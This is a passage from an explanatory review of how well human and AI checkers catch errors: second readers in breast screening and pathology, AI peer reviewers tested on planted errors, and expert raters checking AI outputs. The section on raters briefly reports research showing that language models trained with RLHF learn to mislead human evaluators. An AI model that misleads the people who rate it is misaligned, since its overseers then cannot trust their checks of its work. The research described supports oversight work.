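This estimate rises to about 71 if the 117 cancers that appeared after a dismissal are counted as flagged by a single reader. In fact, 735 women developed cancer before their next screening after both radiologists had passed their mammograms. Many of those tumours were probably invisible or absent when the mammograms were taken. Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which 20% to 25% of such cancers were visible on the earlier mammogram, which would mean about 150 to 180 of the 735. Hindsight probably inflated those figures, but the gap between them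 and 71 still suggests that some cancers were hard for both readers to see.

Overlap between readers varies by programme. *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography* (Batohi, Rahim and colleagues, 2013) found that in London the two readers had disagreed about only 57 of 670 cancers (8.5%). The cancers a second reader adds may also be less dangerous. In the English study, 30.5% of the cancers flagged only by the second reader were DCIS, compared with 22% of the others. Some small or early cancers would never have harmed the woman, so finding 13% more cancers does not mean preventing 13% more deaths.

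### Twelve strategies for breast biopsies

The 115 pathologists in Elmore's breast biopsy study worked alone, but their readings can be combined to estimate what second opinions would achieve. Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016) simulated this in *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation*. They formed every possible ordered group of three pathologists who had read the same slide, about 5.1 million groups in all. If the first two pathologists agreed, their diagnosis stood. If they disagreed, the third reading decided the case, unless all three differed, in which case the simulation used the middle category.

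The team compared each result with the expert panel's diagnosis. Five of the rates show how much the choice of cases and readers matters:

| Cases that receive a second opinion | Share misclassified |
|---|---|
| None | 24.7% |
| Only those first diagnosed as invasive cancer | 23.9% |
| Those where the first pathologist wants one or laboratory policy requires it | 19.2% |
| All | 18.1% |
| All, using only pathologists who see at least 10 breast biopsies a week | 14.3% |

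Part of the improvement in the last row comes from choosing busier pathologists, who misclassified 21.5% of cases even when working alone. Second opinions on invasive cancer made no statistically significant difference, because single readings already matched the panel 96% of the time. Yet about two thirds of American pathology laboratories have policies on second opinions, and most of those policies require one for new diagnoses of invasive cancer. Double-checking a diagnosis that leads to major treatment may still be worthwhile, but such a policy leaves most misclassifications uncorrected.

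Asking pathologists when they want help is more useful, but second opinions also improved accuracy, though less, on cases the first pathologist had not considered difficult.

Atypia remained the hardest category. Single readings misclassified 52% of these cases, and the rate stayed above 34% under every strategy. Voting helped even though most single readings were wrong. The readings were too mild 35% of the time and too severe 17% of the time, so errors in opposite directions could cancel out. If every atypia slide had those same odds, at least two of three pathologists would err in the same direction only 36% of the time.

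Voting doesn't help when most pathologists call a slide benign and the panel calls it atypia. The majority will usually outvote the pathologist who agrees with the panel, and adding more pathologists makes this more likely.

The simulation used the same unusually difficult cases as the original study. It also treated every opinion as independent, but in practice a second pathologist often knows what the first one concluded.

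### Judging before or after seeing another opinion

Elmore's team later tested the effect of that knowledge in a randomised trial, *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022). In the trial, 149 specialists in skin pathology diagnosed biopsies and then, at least a year later, diagnosed the same ones again. Nobody told them the slides were the same, according to UCLA Health's *Want a second opinion?* For a random selection of cases in the second round, the researchers showed them another pathologist's real diagnosis, which was always either more or less severe than their own first one.

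Pathologists who saw a more severe diagnosis were 1.52 times as likely to make their own more severe as those who saw no earlier opinion (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 1.73). Those who saw a milder diagnosis were 1.38 times as likely to make theirs milder. The pattern was similar among pathologists who had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all.

Some participants abandoned a correct diagnosis, but the trial does not show that seeing an earlier opinion lowers accuracy overall. The researchers only showed opinions that differed from the participant's first reading, so participants who were right at first always saw a wrong opinion. In ordinary practice, the earlier opinion could also be right.

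Kerr, Longton and colleagues (2022), in *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions*, compared accuracy on 100 skin biopsies. Single pathologists matched the expert panel 65.3% of the time. Groups of three whose members worked independently matched it 69.2% of the time, and groups whose members saw the earlier diagnoses matched it 69.9%. Seeing the earlier diagnoses made little difference to accuracy on average, perhaps because both mistakes and useful observations spread.

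Seeing one another's opinions did make the pathologists' agreement less informative. All three gave the same diagnosis in 50% of the groups that worked independently and 60% of those that did not. When a group's final diagnosis was wrong, it was unanimous 19% of the time in the independent groups and 30% of the time in the others. By these figures, about 12% of unanimous diagnoses were wrong in the independent groups and 15% in the others. The third pathologist was also more confident after agreeing with the first two, so a doctor reading the reports could easily mistake three similar opinions for three separate confirmations.

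In breast screening, this kind of influence can also prevent arbitration. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues analysed the readings of 1.1 million English mammograms in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (2021). When the first reader recommended a recall, the second reader disagreed 38.6% of the time if they could not see that decision and 33.0% if they could. If the second reader goes along with a mistaken recall, most centres do not send the case to an arbitrator who might catch the mistake.

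Centres recalled 3.96% of women when the second reader could not see the first reader's decision and 4.16% when they could, with no clear difference in the number of cancers found. But first readers, who had no earlier decision to see, also recalled fewer women at the centres where the second reader could not see their decisions. At least part of the gap in recall rates must therefore come from other differences between the centres.

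Checkers may also drop useful objections when they discuss a case. In the lung cancer study that Geijer and Geijer reviewed, two radiologists found 46% of the cancers when they read the X-rays separately and either could flag a cancer. Pairs who read them together and agreed on an answer found only 37%, although their false-alarm rate was lower, at 8% instead of 13%. Kerr and colleagues suggest that two pathologists each record an independent opinion first, then discuss the case if they disagree.

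## AI reviewers tested on planted errors

Editors can now get another opinion from an AI system. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI conference AAAI did this for all 22,977 papers submitted to the main track of its 2026 meeting. To find out what such systems catch, researchers are again planting errors in papers. The method is easier to use with AI, because one model can plant hundreds of errors and others can score the reviews. Researchers can also give the same system both a faulty and a sound copy of a paper, because it can start each review with no memory of the last, whereas a human reviewer would recognise the paper.

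### A benchmark with sound copies

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, describe a benchmark, or standard test, made from 30 preprints (papers posted online, often before peer review). Half are in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and all appeared after the tested models' training data ended.

Each paper comes in four versions. One is unaltered, and each of the others contains four planted errors: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one "general issue", such as a contradiction between sections. Each type of error is subtle in one faulty version, clear in another and blatant in the third. Every paper therefore has 12 errors, except one that had too few equations for the three mathematical errors, which brings the total to 357.

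The subtle errors include writing "affect" for "effect". One clear numerical error changes a running time from 4 minutes to 6, while the paper still claims a 200-fold speed-up from 13 hours. In a blatant one, a paper says that 40% of a set of models are inadmissible and the remaining 75% are acceptable. An AI model proposed each edit, and a program checked that the edit changed the text in exactly one place and that the paper still compiled.

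Three AI judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, compared each review with the list of planted errors and voted on which errors it had identified. One researcher repeated 132 of these decisions, all on one paper, without seeing the judges' verdicts, and reached the same verdict in 127. In the other five, the judges counted an error as found and the researcher did not. The published detection rates may therefore be slightly too high.

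The unaltered copies provide a measure of mistaken criticism, which the human trials lacked. But Zubeldia and colleagues' "false-positive rate" is the share of a system's complaints that are wrong, not the false-alarm rate. The two can move in opposite directions. On the machine learning papers, more detailed instructions reduced GPT-5.5's false complaints from 12 to 9, but its total complaints fell from 131 to 69, so the share that were false rose from 9% to 13%.

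This share was below 10% for most systems. It is less reliable than the detection rates because the judges had no answer key, and even an unaltered paper may contain real mistakes. On general issues, the judges' verdicts on these complaints had correlations of only 0.32 to 0.58, compared with at least 0.90 for the planted errors.

### How the model, the prompt and the tools changed the results

The team gave the same papers to several models with either a one-sentence prompt, which asked for a referee report, or almost 6,000 words of instructions on what to check and how. The table gives the share of planted errors that each system found:

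| System | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, detailed prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 61% | 64% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 53% | 44% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 37% | 11% | 51% |
| Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.7 | 29% | 61% | 34% | 73% |

With the short prompt, the best of these models found about five times as many errors as the worst. Two smaller models that their developers had trained specifically for reviewing found less than 3% of the errors.

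The detailed prompt helped in every case except GPT-5.5 on astrophysics. Because the model stayed the same, the gain shows that a system given an ordinary request for a review can find far fewer errors than it is capable of finding. In Chauvin's study of human readers, detection was also much higher with specific questions.

A shorter, 471-word list of the four error types produced most of the same gain. In astrophysics, however, it raised the share of false complaints from 1–9% with the one-sentence prompt to 17–27%. Many of the extra complaints were about mathematics, the least reliable category.

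Claude Code is a programming agent that can run calculations and download papers. With the short prompt, it only read the paper and replied. With the detailed prompt, it wrote and ran 21 scripts on the astrophysics papers and found 91% of their numerical errors, compared with 79% for the same model without tools. It never downloaded a cited paper.

Skepthical, a system built by the same team, has to retrieve cited papers. It found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, and no other system found more than 27%. This advantage disappeared in machine learning, probably because the models' training had covered that literature better.

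Overall, Skepthical found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 77% in machine learning. Its developers designed the test, although they fixed the system's configuration before choosing the papers. Skepthical combines models from three companies. Its lead over GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt was not statistically significant in either field.

The benchmark also partly tests whether one error distracts from another, as a first finding can in radiology. Systems found 47% of errors when the other three in the same copy were all subtle and 45% when at least one was blatant, a negligible difference. But every faulty copy contained four errors, so the result does not show how often the systems would find an error if it were the only one.

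### Errors left out of the text

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was too easy, so he made the test harder by also deleting important information. In one paper, he removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

Of the 100 planted errors, the best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Pooling the results of all the systems raised the total to 93. If the systems had missed errors independently, their individual rates imply that together they would have missed fewer than one error instead of seven, so they tended to miss the same ones. Running the same model three times found no additional errors.

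All seven of these shared misses were omissions. In one case, Litvak deleted a paper's statements about preregistration (recording the plan before collecting data) and about reporting every measure and exclusion. Without them, a reader can't tell whether the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

An omission can be harder to notice than a contradiction because the reader has to know what a complete paper would contain, rather than just compare two passages. Hopewell and her colleagues found that human reviewers had the same difficulty with trial reports. A list of specific questions like the one Chauvin's beginners used might help AI systems, but Litvak did not test this. His paper also gives no overall detection rate for omissions, so we can't conclude from the seven misses that AI systems usually overlook them.

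Litvak did not measure false alarms either. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 each. About seven per paper identified planted errors, and nobody checked how many of the others were right. An author would have to sort through all 51 to find those seven.

### Why the detection rates differ so much

Other benchmarks have produced much lower figures. In *FLAWS* (2025), Xi, Rao and colleagues had AI models alter machine learning papers so that each contained an error undermining one of its main claims. They then asked five models to list up to ten faulty passages in each paper. The best, GPT 5, included the planted error in 39% of its lists.

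Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference. Two models that anyone can download found 12.1% of the errors during ordinary reviewing and 22.2% when also told to check each paper's claims against its results and figures. They found fewer errors when given the figures as well as the text. Half of the reviews based on text alone described figures the models had never received.

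The best system in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), by Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, found 71.6% of the errors planted in papers from eight subject areas. Six models together found 83.3%. The rate was lower in *ProReviewer* (2026), by Fang, Feng and Gurevych, who report that their system found 27% of a set of planted logical errors, compared with 21% for the best alternative they tested.

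| Benchmark | Planted errors | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 357 of four types | 1% to 81%, depending on system and field |
| Litvak | 100, including omissions | 30% to 71% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Four types in eight subject areas | 72% for the best system |
| Xi and colleagues | 713, each undermining a main claim | 20% to 39% with ten guesses |
| Fang and colleagues | Logical errors | 27% for the best system |
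| Alharbi | 145 contradictions and invalid claims | 12%, or 22% with an instruction to verify |

The choice of models is part of the explanation. GPT-5.5 had the highest rates on three of these benchmarks, while Xi and colleagues tested an earlier generation of models and Alharbi tested much weaker ones.

People who build a benchmark choose how hard it is. Xi and colleagues discarded any error that the model that planted it could find again. Only 7% of the errors GPT 5 planted remained, and this filtering made a low detection rate more likely. Litvak made his test harder after the models found nearly every error in the first version. We can't use either detection rate to estimate what share of the errors in ordinary papers an AI system would catch, because nobody knows how common each kind of error is.

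Scores also depend on how many guesses a system gets. GPT 5's 39% falls to 19% if only its first three passages count, and to 9% if only the first counts. A system that can make 51 comments has many more chances to mention the planted error.

### Scientists compare AI and human reviews

Kim and colleagues compared AI reviewers directly with human reviewers, but did not plant errors. They used 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals for which both the submitted manuscript and the journal's reviews were public. Three AI systems reviewed the same manuscripts, with access to any supplementary files and code. Forty-five scientists, chosen to match the papers' subfields, spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms from the human and AI reviews.

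For each criticism, the scientists decided whether it was correct, whether it was significant and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. A criticism that received the top rating on all three counted as "fully positive". The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. These are the averages across papers:

| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Fully positive criticisms |
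|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79% | 36% |

The AI systems were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but a larger share of their correct criticisms were important. Only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human in fully positive criticisms was statistically significant.

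The study's design probably helped the AI systems. They could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers made nearly nine on average, often including small corrections. Kim and colleagues describe the limit as a stricter standard for AI, but it also encourages a system to leave out its weaker criticisms, which raises the share that are good. In total, the best human reviewers received 544 fully positive ratings and GPT-5.2 received 259.

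The scientists could probably also tell which reviews came from AI, because the survey asked them which AI reviewers matched the human ones and the AI criticisms had a distinctive format of a claim followed by quotations. The AI systems' clearest advantage was on significance, which experts agreed on least. When two scientists rated the same criticisms, they agreed on significance only 60% of the time, compared with 86% for correctness.

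The study's results are more encouraging for adding one AI reviewer than for replacing a whole panel with AI. One AI system raised about 27% of a given human reviewer's points, and another human raised 26%. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and 82% of those were correct. But the AI systems repeated one another far more than people did. When the researchers paired criticisms from different reviewers, 21% of AI pairs made the same point, compared with 3% of human pairs.

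These figures describe the criticisms reviewers made. They are not detection rates, because nobody had a complete list of the papers' flaws.

### What a fair comparison would require

GPT-5.5's 71% and 81% are not directly comparable with the 29% to 33% of major errors that reviewers found in the *BMJ* trial. The *BMJ* team planted flaws such as biased randomisation in medical trials, while many of the errors in Zubeldia's benchmark were altered numbers, equations or citations. The *BMJ*'s reviewers received the journal's usual guidance, and some may have stopped looking once they found a fatal flaw, whereas GPT-5.5 reached 81% when given thousands of words on what to check. Two researchers read the *BMJ* reviews, but AI judges scored most of the newer tests.

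A fair trial would give human reviewers and AI systems the same altered manuscripts, with the same instructions and the same limit on the number of comments. Within each group, some would write an ordinary review and others would look only for errors, since instructions made so much difference. Both groups would also review copies without the planted errors, with different people reading the two versions. Experts who did not know who had written each comment would then count the planted errors found and judge whether the other criticisms were right.

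In the benchmarks by Zubeldia, Litvak, Xi and Alharbi, only AI systems searched the altered papers, so the results cannot show how AI and human reviewers compare at finding planted errors. Alharbi did compare the models with human reviewers, but only on the scores they gave to papers. The models' average scores were between 7.0 and 8.1 out of 10 for every group of papers, including those that human reviewers had clearly rejected.

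Researchers could start by giving AI systems the manuscripts from the *BMJ* trial. But the original articles have been public for decades, so a model might detect an altered passage only because the original was in its training data. New manuscripts would avoid this problem, but the researchers would have to recruit human reviewers again.

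## Expert checking of AI outputs and AI benchmarks

A few studies have measured how well experts catch errors in the output of AI systems. Others have found errors in the answer keys that developers use to test those systems, even though experts had already checked the keys.

### Planted bugs in ChatGPT's code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI had people and AI systems search the same code for bugs. Contractors had inserted these bugs into ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. For example, one function was supposed to return several separate empty lists. After the edit, it returned the same list several times, so a change to one would change them all.

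The contractor then described the bug as if they had found it in a review. They also ran an AI critic on the altered code three times and checked that it missed the bug in at least one run. This rule made the bugs noticeably subtler, although OpenAI did not enforce it strictly.

Other contractors reviewed the altered code. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and came from the pool of raters who had helped train ChatGPT. They could run the code and look things up, and they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer.

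ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained with RLHF to criticise code, reviewed the same code. Contractors then compared four reviews of the same answer side by side. They didn't know who had written each review, and nobody scored their own. They scored whether each review mentioned the planted bug, whether it invented a problem and whether it included trivial complaints.

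Both AI systems caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the human contractors did. McAleese and colleagues say the main reason is that the contractors made fewer comments. They add that the contractors sometimes did not know the software libraries involved, and that some of the bugs were very hard to spot. The smaller number of comments may have more to do with effort than with skill. The researchers also say that some programmers could surely have beaten the AI systems, but that these contractors were typical of those who produced OpenAI's training data.

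However, people invented the fewest problems, followed by CriticGPT and then ChatGPT. In another part of the study, contractors started from CriticGPT's review and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments but seldom added any. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer problems, so the people mainly helped by filtering out the AI's mistakes.

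All the code in these tests had a known bug, so the comparison does not provide a false-alarm rate for sound code. Contractors recorded whether a review contained at least one invented problem, and longer reviews are more likely to contain one. McAleese and colleagues found that systems that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones.

Contractors also compared CriticGPT's reviews with human reviews of code containing bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself and an earlier rater had noticed. They preferred CriticGPT's reviews 63% of the time, compared with more than 80% for code with planted bugs. The natural bugs were easier to find and less severe than the planted ones, partly because the set included only bugs that a rater had already caught.

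### Answers that raters had called flawless

OpenAI looked for missed errors by running CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer alongside the criticism. In 24% of these cases, the second rater agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. Second raters who saw no criticism lowered the rating that much for only 6% of the "flawless" answers they checked.

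The first raters had therefore missed some serious problems, or at least applied a more lenient standard. But the two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% covers answers rated flawless in general. If CriticGPT had flagged a quarter of the answers rated flawless, for example, the problems it helped find would have affected 6% of all of them, no more than second raters found unaided. Some raters may also have believed a false criticism. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that raters sometimes label answers wrongly after reading about invented problems.

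In an earlier experiment, OpenAI also found that people noticed many more flaws in summaries when they could read criticism written by a model (*AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, 2022). Recchia and colleagues put the increase at about 50%.

McAleese and colleagues gave contractors pairs of solutions to difficult programming-contest problems. In each pair, one solution had passed the contest's tests and the other had failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. Their task was close to that of a rater who writes preference labels, except that the tests had established which solution was correct. Contractors became less accurate as the problems got harder, and reading an early AI critic's comments did not help them significantly.

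McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computing power for the task. They had to generate many attempts to get a correct solution to a problem this hard, but the critic examined each solution only once. Their result therefore leaves open whether a stronger critic, or one that made several attempts, could help.

### AI reviewers in everyday programming

OpenAI later built a code reviewer for ordinary software work, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, present as a successor to CriticGPT. The new reviewer can search a project's entire code and run it, whereas CriticGPT was given only a short answer. Human evaluators checked reviews of changes to popular open-source projects and found that the specially trained reviewer's comments were less likely to be wrong or unimportant than those of GPT-5 given only the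 changed lines.

The team chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want the reviewer to make a comment only if its expected value is positive:

$$P(\text{correct}) \times \text{cost saved} - \text{cost of checking} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times \text{cost of a false alarm}$$

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, any comment takes 10 minutes to check, and a wrong one wastes another 20 minutes. A comment is then worth making if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being right. For automatic checks during training, OpenAI instead tries to catch as many mistakes as possible, because a false alarm there doesn't interrupt anyone.

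At OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The share was 46% when an AI system had written the whole change and 53% when a person had. These rates suggest that many comments were helpful, but programmers may sometimes make an unnecessary change to be safe or ignore a correct comment about a minor problem.

The figures also do not show what programmers would have caught without help. Trębacz and colleagues estimated the reviewer's detection rate by testing it on problems that an earlier AI reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, so the test left out any bug the earlier reviewer had missed. They warn that programmers could start to treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

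### Expert verdicts on flawed solutions

*FindTheFlaws*, the collection of correct and faulty solutions that Recchia and colleagues assembled, allows a comparison across several fields. It has five parts, built in different ways:

- The medical part uses GPT-4's answers to exam questions. The researchers selected the questions so that GPT-4 had answered 80% of them wrongly.
- The programming part uses solutions to contest problems. Half are correct, and half contain a bug that GPT-4 inserted and then failed to find when asked to look for it.
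- Another part contains arguments that AI models wrote about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with formal rules of grammar. Experts marked each sentence as sound or flawed.
- The last two parts cover advanced science and mathematics. For the science questions, experts revised most of the faulty solutions to make them more likely to fool a non-expert.

For some of this material, the researchers also compared other experts' verdicts with the reference standard. They treat a correct solution as the positive result, so what they call specificity is the detection rate as defined here. The last column shows how often the expert described the same error as the reference standard, according to an AI grader:

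| Work checked | Faulty items | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Identified the right error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's medical exam answers | 160 | 44% | 8% | 34% |
| Contest code | 317 | 98% | 1% | not measured |
| Arguments about whether the code works | 633 | 92% | 7% | 60% |
| Sentences about law | 196 | 82% | 4% | 59% |
| Sentences about surgery | 39 | 90% | 9% | 85% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 98 | 87% | 1% | 87% |

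The surgery figures come from a majority vote of three clinicians, while the others come from individual experts. For much of the material, the programmers' rates come from comparing one programmer with another, so an error that both missed could make the programmers look more accurate than they were.

Clinicians missed more than half of GPT-4's wrong answers in a test of 222 answers. They approved 146, of which 89 (61%) were wrong. That share is so high partly because 72% of all the answers were wrong. If only 20% had been wrong, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, about 13% of the approved answers would have been wrong.

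The questions may also explain part of the low detection rate. They come from an American exam, but most of the doctors who helped set the reference standard had trained or worked in Britain. Most of the questions had been difficult for GPT-4, and questions that mislead an AI system may mislead doctors too.

But selecting difficult items did not have the same effect on programmers, who caught 98% of the bugs that GPT-4 had missed. They had a good way to check their verdicts, because the researchers asked them for an input on which the faulty program would fail. A doctor can't test a written diagnosis this way. The programmers also only had to decide whether a short program met a precise specification, which was easier than the task OpenAI gave its contractors.

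### Correct conclusions with faulty reasoning

Programmers had much more trouble spotting errors when an argument about code reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. They found problems in GPT-4's arguments for 323 of the 648 contest solutions, although GPT-4 had correctly judged whether the code worked in all of these cases. In most of them, only one of the two programmers noticed a flaw. When Recchia and colleagues treated one programmer's description of the error as correct, the other programmer had identified the same error only 26% of the time.

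Some of these differences may be disagreements about what counts as a flaw, but the result suggests that readers are less likely to examine reasoning closely when they agree with the conclusion.

The high detection rates for surgery, law and Lojban also leave out disputed cases. The researchers tested experts only on sentences that earlier reviewers had agreed were sound or flawed. In the full set of surgery sentences, both reviewers found fault with 598, and only one found fault with another 479. Some of those 479 probably contained errors that were easy to miss, and others were probably flagged by mistake.

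Telling experts that errors are common may help them, but the evidence is mixed. The doctors who helped build the medical part did not know at first that GPT-4 had performed badly on these questions. The researchers told them after 149 questions. One doctor, who answered every question, agreed with the answer key 46% of the time before the warning and 58% afterwards. Among the other doctors, who split the questions between them, agreement stayed at 54%. The questions before and after the warning were different, so the warning may not have caused the first doctor's improvement.

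Newer AI models did better than the experts on much of this material. In the 2026 version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues report that the best of eight models identified the right error in 80% of the faulty medical answers, compared with 34% for clinicians. For correct conclusions with faulty reasoning, the best model reached 40%. The best model did about as well as the experts on Lojban and surgery.

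These comparisons may favour the models. The original medical questions have been public since 2021, so they may have been in the models' training data. An AI grader decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error, and Recchia and colleagues warn that it may be biased towards certain styles of explanation.

### Errors in expert-checked benchmarks

*FindTheFlaws* also shows how hard it is to establish a reference standard, even with several experts. For 97 of the 319 medical questions (30%), neither of the two doctors chose the answer in the key. Recchia and colleagues could not tell whether the doctors were wrong, the key was wrong or British and American practice differed, so they excluded these questions from their results. They also excluded seven of the 198 science questions because their experts disagreed with the question writers.

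Errors turned up in other benchmarks after developers had used them widely. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems with tests that check whether a solution works. Software developers had screened the problems for unfair tests before OpenAI released the set in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it had audited had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

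OpenAI chose those 138 problems because AI models often failed them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. The other 362 may contain errors too, but checking only the problems that models often fail is a poor way to find tests that accept wrong solutions, because models pass such tests more often.

In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation, also released a corrected version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems that mathematicians had written and reviewed. The new version addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The share with wrong answers may be lower, because a problem can also have an error in its wording. Neither correction shows what share of errors the original experts caught, because the counts exclude those they caught before release.

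### Research results that experts rejected

Experts sometimes reject AI work that looks complete. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one of the projects with a different model and got a similar outcome.

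These authors were unusually well placed to judge the work because they had already studied the same questions, an advantage that a rater seeing a problem for the first time lacks. Two rejections do not give a detection rate, and the study does not show how often the same authors would have rejected sound work.

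## How raters of AI outputs differ from journal reviewers

The people who rejected the agents' results already knew the problems well. Like journal reviewers, raters usually see a problem for the first time, but they work under different conditions. To catch an error, a rater or reviewer has to examine the passage that contains it, recognise the error and report it, so a difference in conditions affects detection only if it changes one of those steps.

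### Conditions that may help raters

An answer of a few hundred words is easier to check in full than a journal article, so raters should catch more of the errors, but only if they can recognise them. Clinicians in Recchia's study missed more than half of GPT-4's wrong exam answers, even though these were far shorter than a manuscript.

Comparing two answers can also help raters catch errors, because a difference between the answers suggests where to check. A rater who would have accepted a dose of 50 mg may look it up if the other answer gives 5 mg. Comparison doesn't provide this clue if both answers contain the same mistake. OpenAI's test with pairs of contest solutions can't show how much comparing helps, because the contractors did not also judge solutions one at a time.

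The *BMJ* did not pay the reviewers in its trial, whereas AI raters work for money. The Swedish article *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* (Dagens PS) cites the recruiter Mercor's figures of $12 to $25 an hour for simple tasks and $75 to $200 for work by licensed professionals. Some advertisements offer more, up to $250 for a dermatologist (Mint, *Job seekers find a new source of income*) and $400 for a civil rights attorney (PYMNTS).

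Good pay may attract better raters and lead them to take more care, but there is little evidence that it makes them accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid evaluators $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one. Before the model's RLHF training, more than 40% of the verdicts were wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Every evaluator could earn the bonus, so the experiment can't rule out that they would have done worse without it.

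The evidence for written rubrics is better. COBPeer's specific questions raised detection from 19% to 84%, although false alarms also rose. But Bruce and colleagues combined two trials of checklists at a medical journal and found no improvement in the final manuscripts. Raters who must score each item of a rubric are more like COBPeer's readers, who had to answer every question.

Raters can often test code by running it, but they cannot test a legal memorandum that way. In Wen's experiment, programming evaluators could write their own tests, and at first they approved 30% of the wrong programs. Evaluators of the reading questions, who could not run tests, approved 41% to 47% of the wrong answers. Testing may explain only part of this gap, because the programming evaluators also had more time and a different task. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program,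 which a faulty program can easily pass.

A developer can also mix in items with known answers, as exam boards do with seeds, and drop the raters who do badly on them. This should raise the average, but perhaps not by much. When weaker reviewers chose to drop out of the *BMJ* trial, those who stayed had caught an average of 2.67 errors in the first paper, compared with 2.58 for everyone. Removing people for missing errors might raise the average more.

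Choosing raters by their credentials is less promising. bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, but academic rank and formal training did not predict who wrote good journal reviews. Raters who fear removal may also give the verdict they think a supervisor would give.

Raters may also encounter errors more often than journal reviewers do. According to Dagens PS, Mercor's experts write cases and problems hard enough to make a model fail, and then correct its answer, so they expect mistakes and have some idea where to look. This probably helps them find errors, since the breast radiologists in Evans's study detected a larger share of cancers when cancer was common.

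Finally, a developer can collect several labels for the same question. The Nation (2025) cites an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers, which is enough people to label many questions more than once, though the estimate does not show how often Google does so. The benefit depends on how many errors raters share. In Wen's programming task, evaluators' judgments had a correlation of 0.63 with one another and 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If the evaluators were all alike, the average judgment of *k* of them would have a correlation with correctness of

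$$0.49\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\times 0.63}}$$

This gives 0.56 for three evaluators and never exceeds 0.62, however many the developer adds, because their shared misses remain.

### Conditions that may hurt raters

*BMJ* reviewers spent nearly two hours on each test paper. Raters' time varies far more. The 凤凰网 feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes a Mercor project on which each task took several hours and another worker then checked the result. A communications expert told bianet that her client had sharply cut the time allowed for each task and refused to pay for tasks that ran over. She also said that the rubrics kept changing and team leaders rarely answered questions.

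Minutes per item can exaggerate the difference between raters and reviewers, because raters judge shorter items. A rater who spends 5 minutes on a 300-word answer covers 60 words a minute, and a reviewer who spends 117 minutes on a 4,000-word paper covers about 34. However, checking a short answer can require a lot of other reading. Wen's evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,750 words, which would take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

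Raters with less time should catch fewer errors, but the size of the effect is unclear. *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers* (Kulstad, 2007) suggested testing whether the time reviewers spend predicts the quality of their reviews. In Cole's study, published researchers who took at least the median time still found only 11.5% of the discrepancies, so more time alone does not guarantee that reviewers catch errors.

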